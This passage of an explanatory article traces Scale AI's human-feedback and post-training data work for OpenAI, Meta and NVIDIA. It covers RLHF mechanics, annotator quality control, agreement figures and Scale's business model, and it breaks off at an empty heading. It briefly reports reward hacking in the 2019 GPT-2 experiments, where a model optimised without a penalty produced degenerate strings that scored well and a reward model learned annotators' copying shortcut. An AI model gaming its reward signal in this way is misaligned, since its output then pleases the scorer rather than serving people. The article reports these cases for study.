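# Scale AI's human feedback and post-training data for frontier AI labs

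## How human feedback trains a model, and Scale's first work for OpenAI, 2016 to 2022

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells human-made training data to AI developers. It started in 2016, and Contrary Research names Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo as its founders. Its early business was labeling images for self-driving cars, and by January 2017 it was writing about such data on its blog. Customers uploaded photographs and laser scans from vehicle sensors, and Scale's annotators, the people it pays to label data, marked the cars, bicycles and pedestrians. Many annotators work through Remotasks, Scale's gig-work platform. The company said in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) that it set up Remotasks separately to protect its customers' confidentiality, and that most workers there are part-time or supplementing another income. From 2019 Scale also supplied judgments about text. OpenAI, Meta,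 Google and other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have used human-made data of this kind to turn raw language models into assistants.

### From predicting text to answering people

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of writing, much of it from the web. During this stage, called pretraining, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the correct next word a higher probability. A model with only this training writes plausible continuations, which are often useless as answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, a large OpenAI model, a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments.

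Post-training is all the training after pretraining, meant to make the model useful, accurate and safe. Much of it uses demonstrations and preference comparisons. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes and the model learns to imitate. In a preference comparison, a person picks the best of two or more model answers to the same prompt. An annotator can often recognize a good summary without being able to write one, and comparisons also expose mistakes that appear only in the model's own writing.

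A model may produce millions of answers in training, far too many for people to judge. Researchers therefore use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how much people would like it. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward the kinds of answer that score highly. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its original behavior. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

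### The 2019 experiments with GPT-2

Researchers had first used the method on Atari games and simulated robots. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They used four tasks: continuing a book passage cheerfully, continuing one with vivid description, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles.

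Scale provided the annotators. OpenAI's software sent a prompt and four candidate texts to Scale's programming interface, which returned a number from 0 to 3 showing which text the annotator thought was best. Offering four candidates instead of two made better use of the time an annotator spent reading the prompt. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which worked badly because good annotators used the numbers differently and their ratings drifted as the model changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, annotators could also fool the quality checks with simple strategies.

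The reward model learned from these choices as follows. Write $r(x,y)$ for its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_b$ for the answer that the annotator chose. Training makes the following quantity, averaged over all the choices, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{e^{r(x,y_0)}+e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}+e^{r(x,y_3)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. Suppose the four answers score 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11, so the first answer gets a probability of 7.39/12.11, or 0.61. If the annotator did choose the first answer, the loss is about 0.49. If the annotator chose one of the answers with a score of 0, the loss is about 2.49, and training corrects the scores more strongly. (The formula in the paper omits the minus sign that a loss needs. Minimizing it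 as it stands would teach the reward model to give people's favorites low scores.)

For the reinforcement learning step, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = r(x,y) - \beta \, \bigl( \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \rho(y \mid x) \bigr)$$

Here $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value used for news summaries, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points, for an answer that the model in training is ten times as likely to write as the original. A reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, and without the penalty a language model will learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. When the researchers removed the penalty from a sentiment task, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily". In the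 style tasks, annotators judged only mood or vividness, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

The team learned by accident how closely this training method follows the annotators' instructions. A programming error flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty, which trained the model to produce text that would score as low as possible but still read fluently. The instructions had told annotators to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

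Training for style took little human data. With 5,000 comparisons, annotators preferred the trained model to plain GPT-2 in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and models trained on 20,000 did about equally well. Each run included 2 million practice answers, or 400 for each of the 5,000 comparisons. In 77% of cases, the model trained on human choices also beat one trained using a program that had learned sentiment from Amazon reviews instead.

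Training a model to summarize took 60,000 comparisons and gave a stranger result. The table shows how often at least two of three Scale annotators preferred the model's summary to an alternative, over 1,024 texts of each kind.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
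| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model had become what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, though it usually skipped greetings and other preamble. Copying made its summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copier's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained to imitate human summaries. That model often swapped names or combined sentences incorrectly.

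Annotators also preferred copied text to summaries by human writers, which accuracy alone cannot explain. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers read the human summaries and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They attributed the annotators' preference to a shortcut. The instructions told annotators to mark down inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Checking whether a summary is copied is much quicker than checking whether it is true, so an annotator in a hurry could pick the copy. Quality control failed to catch this habit, and the reward model learned it.

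The agreement figures show how hard such a habit was to detect. When choosing the best of four texts, two of the paper's authors agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues report that authors and Scale's annotators agreed 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% on Reddit summaries. Their appendix instead gives those figures for pairs of annotators, and reports 44% for sentiment and 38% for summaries between an author and an annotator. Both versions are above chance, so Scale's data carried a real signal, but both are well below the authors' agreement with each other. Because even careful researchers disagreed on about two items in five, an answer that looked wrong was weak evidence against the annotator who gave it. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that, because people from the same Scale workforce both trained and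 graded the models, a high grade showed little more than that a model had learned to please them.

### Scale's hidden test tasks

Part of the difficulty came from OpenAI's design. The researchers at first believed that annotators had to judge new output throughout training, because a reward model trained only on the original GPT-2's text might give inaccurate scores once training had changed GPT-2's output. Scale therefore had to return answers in about half an hour, which was too little time for one annotator to review another's work.

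Scale AI described its answer in a post on November 12, 2019, entitled *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*. It had built what it called an automatic benchmark mining system, guided by the principle of using the "people we have highest trust in". According to the appendix by Ziegler and colleagues, a small group of trusted annotators first learned the task from OpenAI's instructions. Scale had them answer many items and kept the ones on which several of them agreed as benchmarks. It then mixed the benchmarks into the real work of its freelancers, who could not tell which was which. Software continually estimated each freelancer's reliability, adjusted how often it tested them, and removed those who did poorly.

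*OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*, a summary on a website for vendors' case studies, reports a throughput of about 5,000 labels an hour with a delay of under 30 minutes. At that speed, 60,000 comparisons take twelve hours. Scale applied to patent the system in December 2019. The patent, *Automatic Benchmarking of Labeling Tasks* (Herman, Bubna and colleagues, 2022), describes a general method for both text and images. The method collects labels from proven annotators, discards the outliers, and combines the rest into a benchmark. It then scores all other annotators against that benchmark and adjusts their later tasks according to their scores. Two of the inventors, Akshat Bubna and Shariq Hashme, are also the two Scale employees whom the GPT-2 researchers thank by name.

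According to the case-study summary, the system met OpenAI's targets and filtered out careless and malicious workers. OpenAI's account is less favorable. Ziegler and colleagues credit Scale with significant work on its quality systems, but report that high quality was hard to sustain and that they often discovered a decline only after a training run had ended. By the time the system identified a poor annotator, that person's answers might already have shaped the reward model. The benchmarks consisted of text from the original GPT-2, so freelancers could begin to tell tests from real work as the model in training changed. Testing annotators on items where trusted people agree also may not expose shortcuts. For example, an annotator who always picks the copied summary can pass if that summary is usually the accurate one.

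OpenAI said data quality was the factor that limited its results. It planned to collect data in large batches, with training between them, to leave time to check the work.

### Closer supervision, and InstructGPT

The next project again used Reddit summaries but changed how OpenAI worked with annotators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) thank their contractors individually, along with a colleague who helped hire them. According to a newsletter summary of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired a few contractors and paid them a flat hourly rate, instead of following the usual practice of using an anonymous online crowd. Hourly pay removes much of the incentive to work fast, which had made copying attractive.

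OpenAI then used the approach in a project on summarizing whole books. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's quality control, which came from the 2020 work. A second annotator would often write detailed comments on a finished task, the first could reply, and the researchers talked with both over Slack. In 2019, software had instead checked annotators by computing a hidden score.

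InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, extended this method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale. They do not report how many came through each company, so Scale may have supplied most of them or only a handful.

OpenAI chose the team with a screening test, because customers' prompts could be toxic, sexual, violent or political. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and researchers measured how often these labels matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6. Those who passed received training and detailed instructions,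 used OpenAI's own labeling software and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI deliberately kept the team small to make this contact possible. Scale's role had narrowed since 2019, when it ran the quality control. For InstructGPT, it was one of two sources of workers, and OpenAI selected and supervised them.

The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired through the same companies to test whether the results held for people who had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, even though OpenAI had not screened them. The screening test therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement over 2019. Part of the improvement is arithmetic, because random choices among four texts agree 25% of the time, while random choices between two agree 50% of the time. One common correction divides the agreement above chance by the maximum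 possible above chance. If the InstructGPT figure refers to pairs of answers, as the training data did, 72.6% becomes 0.45. The 60% for the GPT-2 researchers becomes 0.47, and the 38% and 46% from 2019 become 0.17 and 0.28. The tasks differed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the 2022 contractors were about as consistent as the 2019 researchers.

The work used demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning, in that order. The training set for imitation held 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Annotators wrote 11,295 of those prompts because early GPT-3 users rarely phrased requests as instructions. The reward model was trained on 33,207 prompts, most of them from customers. For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers, which yielded between six and 36 pairs. The loss function was the 2019 formula reduced to two answers, so scores of 2 and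 1 imply a 0.73 probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. The final step used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels. RLHF on its own made the model worse at some standard language tests, and the team reversed most of the drop by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning.

Annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Both models had 175 billion parameters. Annotators also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The second group of annotators favored InstructGPT at about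 the same rate as the first. This partly addresses the worry from 2019 that a model learns only to produce what its own graders like, though both groups came through the same two companies. InstructGPT also needed little additional computation. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, while the imitation and reinforcement learning runs for the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 and 60.

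The annotators' instructions still affected the model's behavior. InstructGPT hedged even on easy questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came from telling annotators to reward humility about what one knows. Because of cost, only one person labeled most comparisons, so the reward model's training data usually didn't show whether other annotators would have disagreed.

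Nineteen of the contractors answered a demographic survey. About three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. They were generalists, and the researchers usually told them to skip any item that required expertise they lacked. Labs later paid specialists to handle such items.

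## Llama 2, mass preference data and the "data foundry" pitch, 2023 to mid-2024

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained in much the same way as InstructGPT. Its success led other AI developers to pursue similar products. They could follow OpenAI's published method, but they had to collect the human judgments themselves. Nathan Lambert is a researcher who has bought such data for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. In *Alignment-as-a-service*, an early 2024 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, he recalls that at one point in 2023 RLHF had looked like a limited market for developers concerned with safety. By early 2024, he writes, companies also wanted it for skills such as mathematics and had shifted a lot of their data spending to it. According to a Forbes report that Lambert quotes, which relied on two unnamed people, this demand had helped triple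 Scale's annualized revenue in under two years.

### What Meta collected for Llama 2

Meta gave the most detailed public account of what a large developer was paying for. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, which Meta let others download and build on. To make the chat versions, the researchers began with demonstrations. Third parties offered millions of examples, but many lacked variety and quality. Results improved noticeably when the team set these aside and used a few thousand better examples that annotators wrote for Meta through vendors.

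Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, about twice as many as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. By then the researchers had compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the model they had trained on such data, and found the model's were often just as good. They moved their effort to preference comparisons, arguing that a model that imitates people also picks up the habits of weaker writers and cannot surpass the best ones, a limit that comparisons do not impose.

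Touvron and colleagues also found that data from different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to "markedly different" model performance, so a buyer could not treat demonstrations as interchangeable and choose on price alone. They do not name the vendors or give figures for the differences.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, received answers from two versions of the model and picked one. The annotator then rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better/unsure. Some annotators judged helpfulness. Others judged safety, often with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons. Conversations averaged 3.9 turns.

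Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch held 5,561 and the last 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and the existing ones became faster. Anthropic's public datasets of the same kind held about 166,000 comparisons in total.

In 2019 OpenAI had asked Scale for labels within half an hour so that the reward model could keep up with the changing language model. Meta instead gathered a new batch of labels on its latest models before each new round of training. The researchers asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, but the share of pairs that annotators rated negligibly different still rose sharply as both answers got better.

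Meta chose its annotators with four tests, which covered grammar and writing, sensitive topics, grading other people's answers, and writing new ones. On the grading test, a candidate had to match the Meta team's judgment on more than 26 of 31 questions. Content managers then approved, edited or rejected the annotators' finished work.

### Training on the strength of a preference

InstructGPT's reward model learned only which answer an annotator preferred. Meta also used the strength of the preference, by adding a margin $m$ to the loss:

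$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between their scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher and there is no margin, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, the probability falls to 0.50, the loss rises to 0.69, and training pushes the two scores apart almost twice as hard. The reward model therefore has to leave a wider gap when the chosen answer is clearly better than when it is only slightly better.

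The researchers tried two sets of margins. The small set ran from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for a near-tie, and the large set from 3 down to 0. The table shows how often each helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on test pairs.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
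| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margin raised the reward model's accuracy by about half a percentage point, but accuracy depended far more on how clear the preference was. The model matched annotators on about four in five clear cases and did little better than chance on near-ties, where people also agree less with one another. Its accuracy was still rising with each batch of data when collection ended, which was the paper's most valuable result for a company that sells comparisons.

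Meta used the reward model mainly for rejection sampling. The largest chat model wrote several answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained the language model to imitate the highest-scoring answer instead of a human-written demonstration. Meta did not add reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI had used until late in the project.

### Llama 3 and machine-written answers

Meta went further in this direction with Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For each prompt annotators wrote, the latest model typically produced 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model selected one for training by imitation. Models produced most of the data for this stage. Meta generated more than 2.7 million examples for programming alone, and called this method "unconstrained by the expertise level of annotators".

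Annotators still compared answers in each of the six rounds of post-training, but Meta dropped the margin from the loss because it helped less as the data grew. It used the strength ratings instead to discard pairs in which the answers were too similar. Annotators could also edit the winning answer, or tell the model how to improve it, which gave some prompts three ranked answers instead of two. Meta also replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, which uses the comparisons to adjust the language model itself, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. This took less computation and worked better in Meta's tests.

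When Meta trained its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own programming answers, the model did not improve and sometimes got worse. Training helped once Meta ran the code and kept only the examples that passed every check. A computer can't test in this way whether advice is useful or an explanation is clear, so Meta still needed people for those judgments. General English conversation made up 82% of the comparisons for Llama 3.

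### What ties Scale to Meta and OpenAI

Neither Llama paper names Scale or any other vendor in its account of how Meta collected the comparisons. Touvron and colleagues thank their annotators as a group, along with the Meta staff who organized the work. In *Scale’s Series F*, a May 2024 post, Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang (2024), lists Meta among the organizations Scale supplied with data and among its new investors. Lambert had heard rumors that Scale worked with every major lab. He and others on a podcast also estimated from known contracts that the Llama 2 comparisons had cost Meta $6 million to $10 million, or about $4 to $7 each. He infers that large contracts of this kind probably went to Scale. There is good evidence that Meta was a customer by 2024, but it does not show what share of either dataset came from Scale.

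The best-known announcement about Scale and OpenAI from this period came in August 2023, when OpenAI named Scale a preferred partner for companies that wanted to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is, to train the finished model further on their own examples. Scale named Brex, a financial technology company, as an early customer and recommended its own data service for preparing the examples. The companies owned their data, and OpenAI promised not to train other models on it. Scale was therefore serving OpenAI's customers, and the partnership does not show how much training data, if any, OpenAI itself bought from Scale that year.

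### How Scale made data for NVIDIA

NVIDIA, which designs the chips used to train most large models and also trains models itself, did name its vendor. It published two datasets that it had made with Scale, together with the procedure for each. (The lead researcher, Zhilin Wang of NVIDIA, shares a surname with Scale's founder.)

A reward model trained on plain comparisons may learn to favor length, because longer answers often win. To address this, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so that a model could learn to tell length apart from quality. Scale wrote about half of the 10,459 prompts, and the rest were generated from templates. An NVIDIA model wrote four answers to each prompt.

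Scale supplied about 200 US-based annotators. They took an English test and then a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings. One annotator rated each answer, at least two people reviewed each rating, and software ran further checks. NVIDIA checked the work again and kept 37,120 rated answers.

For the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA used about 1,000 annotators through Scale, again in the United States (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Early trials had convinced the team that agreement between annotators was crucial, because a reward model cannot learn a consistent standard from inconsistent ratings. At least three people now rated every answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed best. Annotators also rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which helped them keep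 the scores in proportion. NVIDIA removed prompts containing code because the annotators lacked the expertise to judge it.

The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. In the version NVIDIA used, a disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. Agreement on helpfulness began at 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale then clarified the instructions for awkward cases, such as how to rate an answer to an unclear request, and Scale removed the ratings of annotators it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Agreement then rose to 0.706. Finally, NVIDIA dropped the prompts on which raters were still more than 2 points apart, about 10% of the total, which raised agreement to 0.791.

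Part of this rise came from throwing out ratings that disagreed, which raises agreement even if people judge no better. The last step did only this. The earlier gain came from both clearer instructions and the same kind of selection, and NVIDIA does not report how much each contributed. Some qualities also stayed hard to judge, with agreement on coherence ending at only 0.428.

In this filtering, Scale and NVIDIA together excluded about half of the annotations. The finished dataset held 21,362 rated answers to 10,681 prompts. At three ratings per answer, that is about 64,000 ratings kept, out of perhaps 128,000 collected.

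NVIDIA tested the result in 2024 by training reward models on four datasets, including Open Assistant, which was made by volunteers, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. NVIDIA tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model passes a task if it scores the better answer higher.

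| Training data | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |

HelpSteer2 beat its predecessor, HelpSteer, by almost 23 points with fewer rated answers. The datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, so the gap does not measure the effect of more careful rating alone. HelpSteer's prompts were mostly business tasks, many with long documents attached, and one model wrote all the answers. Most HelpSteer2 prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The answers in HelpSteer2 came from a range of models, most of them newer, and in 5.9% of cases from Scale's annotators. NVIDIA did not test the effect of extra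 raters separately.

### The data foundry

By May 2024 Scale was presenting this work as basic infrastructure for the AI industry. In a May 21 post, Alexandr Wang announced a $1 billion financing that valued the company at $13.8 billion. Part of the money went to buying shares from existing shareholders. Accel led the round, Meta and Amazon joined, and NVIDIA, already a shareholder, invested again. Meta and NVIDIA were both customers and investors.

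Scale called itself the "data foundry" for AI. Wang argues that AI depends on data, computing power and algorithms, with Scale supplying the data. He writes that larger models will need exponentially more data, which raises the question of whether it will run out. He answers with three principles. "Data abundance" means producing enough data that a shortage never holds back progress, and he calls abundance "a choice". "Frontier data" means material for abilities that models still lack, such as complex reasoning and acting as agents. The third principle, measurement and evaluation, calls for tests that give people reason to be confident in AI systems.

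The term "foundry" comes from the chip industry, where companies such as Taiwan's TSMC make chips that other companies design. Lambert examined the comparison in a second essay, Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* (2024). He describes Scale as claiming a place in data like that of Nvidia and TSMC in hardware. He calls this clever marketing that leaves out the fact that AI companies get most of their training data for free.

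Llama 2 supports his point. Meta pretrained it on 2 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), and the text in its 1.4 million comparisons came to about 0.1% of that. Wang's claim about exponential growth relies on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size and data. Researchers worked out these laws mainly for pretraining, and they do not show that the need for human judgments will grow at the same rate. The better evidence for Wang's view is that the Llama 2 reward model was still improving when Meta stopped collecting comparisons.

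Scale resembled a chip foundry in some ways. Many competing labs needed the same scarce supply, and Lambert reports that customers had to book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks in advance. Vendors favored well-known buyers and offered discounts on the first batches. But a chip foundry spreads the large fixed cost of its plant over many orders, while Scale had to pay people again for every new batch and could not easily resell their work. Lambert says that as a buyer he would insist that no other customer receive his prompts, and comparisons lose value once a lab has trained a newer model. Customers came back because they needed fresh comparisons, but producing them kept Scale's costs rising with its sales.

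Lambert therefore expected thin margins. He argued that if demand for skilled annotators grew, much of the extra money would go to the annotators, who were free to work elsewhere. He thought the best outcome for a data foundry was a valuation like that of Uber or Airbnb, which also organize a supply they do not produce.

Scale also faced pressure from competitors. Lambert lists Surge AI, Invisible, Prolific and Toloka among its smaller rivals and says Surge had won some of Anthropic's business. Google was bringing annotators in-house. Lambert found the vendors largely alike, and public data could not show whether switching between them improved a model. His own experience suggests the buyer's skill also mattered. At Hugging Face, his team bought six weeks of preference comparisons but was not ready to use them well. The final batches, which should have helped most, compared answers from models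 the team had little confidence in.

The largest risk Lambert saw was that models would replace the annotators. He judged that the market for human-written answers was already shrinking among the leading labs, because the best models were more reliable than people on all but the most specialized topics. He cited Thomas Scialom, a leader of Meta's post-training, as saying he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF and none on demonstrations. Lambert guessed that a good machine-made dataset would cost at least 100 times less than a human one.

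NVIDIA came close to this in practice. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the company used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples in post-training its largest model, half of them demonstrations and half HelpSteer2 data. Models generated more than 98% of the rest. A reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, rather than human raters, then filtered the machine-written conversations and ranked many of the machine-written answers. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the reward model picked the better answer 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a language model that NVIDIA prompted to judge the answers.

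Machines were less good at inventing varied requests, and Lambert considered that variety the main advantage of human data. NVIDIA's results are consistent with his view. When one model answered both machine-written prompts and prompts from real users, its answers to the machine-written ones scored as more helpful on average, and NVIDIA concluded that those prompts were easier.

Lambert also saw room for growth in tasks that human experts could do reliably but models could not. He published a price quote from Scale, altered to protect his source, that fits this view. Basic instructions, which models were already replacing, were fairly cheap, while a scientific report was extremely expensive.

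## From general crowds to expert contractors, 2024 to mid-2025

An annotator can improve a model only by seeing what is wrong with its answer or by writing a better one. By 2024 the best models wrote about as well as ordinary annotators on general subjects. A general reader would miss many of their remaining errors, such as a false step in a proof or an unsafe drug dose. In earlier projects, OpenAI and NVIDIA had left out much of the material that needed expertise. Rojas (2025) reported for the news agency AFP, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, that more capable models need people with specialized knowledge to judge their answers in mathematics, chemistry and less common languages.

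Labs also needed new problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a known one or runs its code against tests. This method doesn't require a person to judge each attempt, but people still have to supply problems with reliable answers. A problem that the model always solves is of little use, because every attempt earns the same score and there is no better attempt to reinforce. Useful problems are those that the model often fails but a specialist can solve.

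### What an expert contractor produces

Customers' instructions vary, but in a typical full task, an expert writes a question from their own field and tries it on a current model. If the model answers correctly, the expert makes the question harder or drops it. Otherwise, the expert writes a correct solution, with enough working for someone else to follow, and turns it into a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer must contain. A reviewer with a similar background then checks that the question has a defensible answer, that the solution is correct and that the rubric would separate good answers from bad ones.

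*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Scale, shows the finished package in a medical example. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The solution multiplies his base deficit, a measure of the excess acid, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. It then recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for the dose of 150 and 4 for explaining why the first dose is partial. Items worth fewer points cover the working and the patient's details, and an answer loses a point if it ignores the danger of overcorrection. A general annotator could check the multiplication but might well accept 780 as the dose.

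### Outlier's recruits and their pay

Scale recruits such people through Outlier, its platform for language-model work. Fast Company Middle East's *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training* describes the platform in late 2024. Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, said it had paid hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of thousands of freelancers in roughly a year. Remotasks, by then the smaller platform, still handled mostly work on images and self-driving cars. Outlier was advertising hundreds of roles, in languages from Norwegian to Farsi and in subjects including nuclear physics, philosophy and law. At times Scale sought out people with doctorates or medals from international mathematics competitions. But one contributor the magazine interviewed, who trained models for about 40 hours a week, had previously worked with elementary school pupils who needed extra help.

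Bloomberg reported in 2025 that, by Scale's own count, about 12% of the contributors who worked on improving models had a doctorate and more than 40% had a master's, law or business degree. No outside body has audited those figures, and independent evidence covers only parts of the workforce. NVIDIA required relevant degrees for one portion of a dataset it bought from Scale, and most of the 35 European contributors interviewed for a 2026 report were graduates. This evidence confirms that Scale could find educated people, but not what share of its contributors they made up. Contributors with degrees were also not necessarily working in the right field.

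Pay is equally hard to establish. In *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, an article for the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, Carrer (2026) reports that European contributors recalled advertisements promising $30 to $40 an hour. Fast Company Middle East reports complaints that rates and the supply of work were unpredictable, and that support staff were hard to reach when payments went wrong. In November 2024, Zhu announced that contributors would see pay rates while they worked, and said support now settled 90% of pay questions within three days.

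Customers paid far more for an expert's work than for a simple comparison. Reuters reported in June 2025 that one complex annotation could cost as much as $100. Lambert estimated that one Llama 2 comparison cost $4 to $7, though a comparison takes much less work than writing a problem with a solution and a rubric. At $40 an hour, $100 would buy two and a half hours of an expert's time, with nothing left for review, software or Scale's margin.

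### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA again named its vendors when it moved from general annotators to specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 preference comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale recruited and managed the annotators for about 80% of the comparisons, and the language-services company Translated handled the rest.

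| Subset | Comparisons | Vendor | Requirement for annotators | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale | No specialist requirement | 0.896 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | Scale | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

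The code subset covers 14 programming languages, with Python making up 38%. The multilingual subset covers 13 natural languages, led by Chinese at 30%. Seventeen models supplied the answers. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on a scale running from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use a language model. For code, they also judged whether the program followed established style and had enough comments for a reader to understand it.

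Specialists agreed with one another on technical questions about as closely as general annotators did on general questions. As with HelpSteer2, however, these figures cover only the data left after NVIDIA filtered out disagreements.

Scale's annotators usually rated one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often rated the two nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. The code prompts came from the same collection, yet annotators still expressed strong preferences on them, which weakens the second explanation. If the difference comes from training, a reward model may learn a vendor's rating habits as well as its annotators' knowledge.

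NVIDIA used the data to train reward models, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. By then the top reward models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, the test NVIDIA had used for HelpSteer2, so the team used harder tests. Its best models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, where the previous best was 70.1%, and 73.7% on JudgeBench. Specialist judgment may have contributed to the gain, but the data's size and length could also explain it. The dataset was more than four times the size of NVIDIA's previous set of comparisons, and its conversations were much longer.

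### How a rubric becomes a training signal

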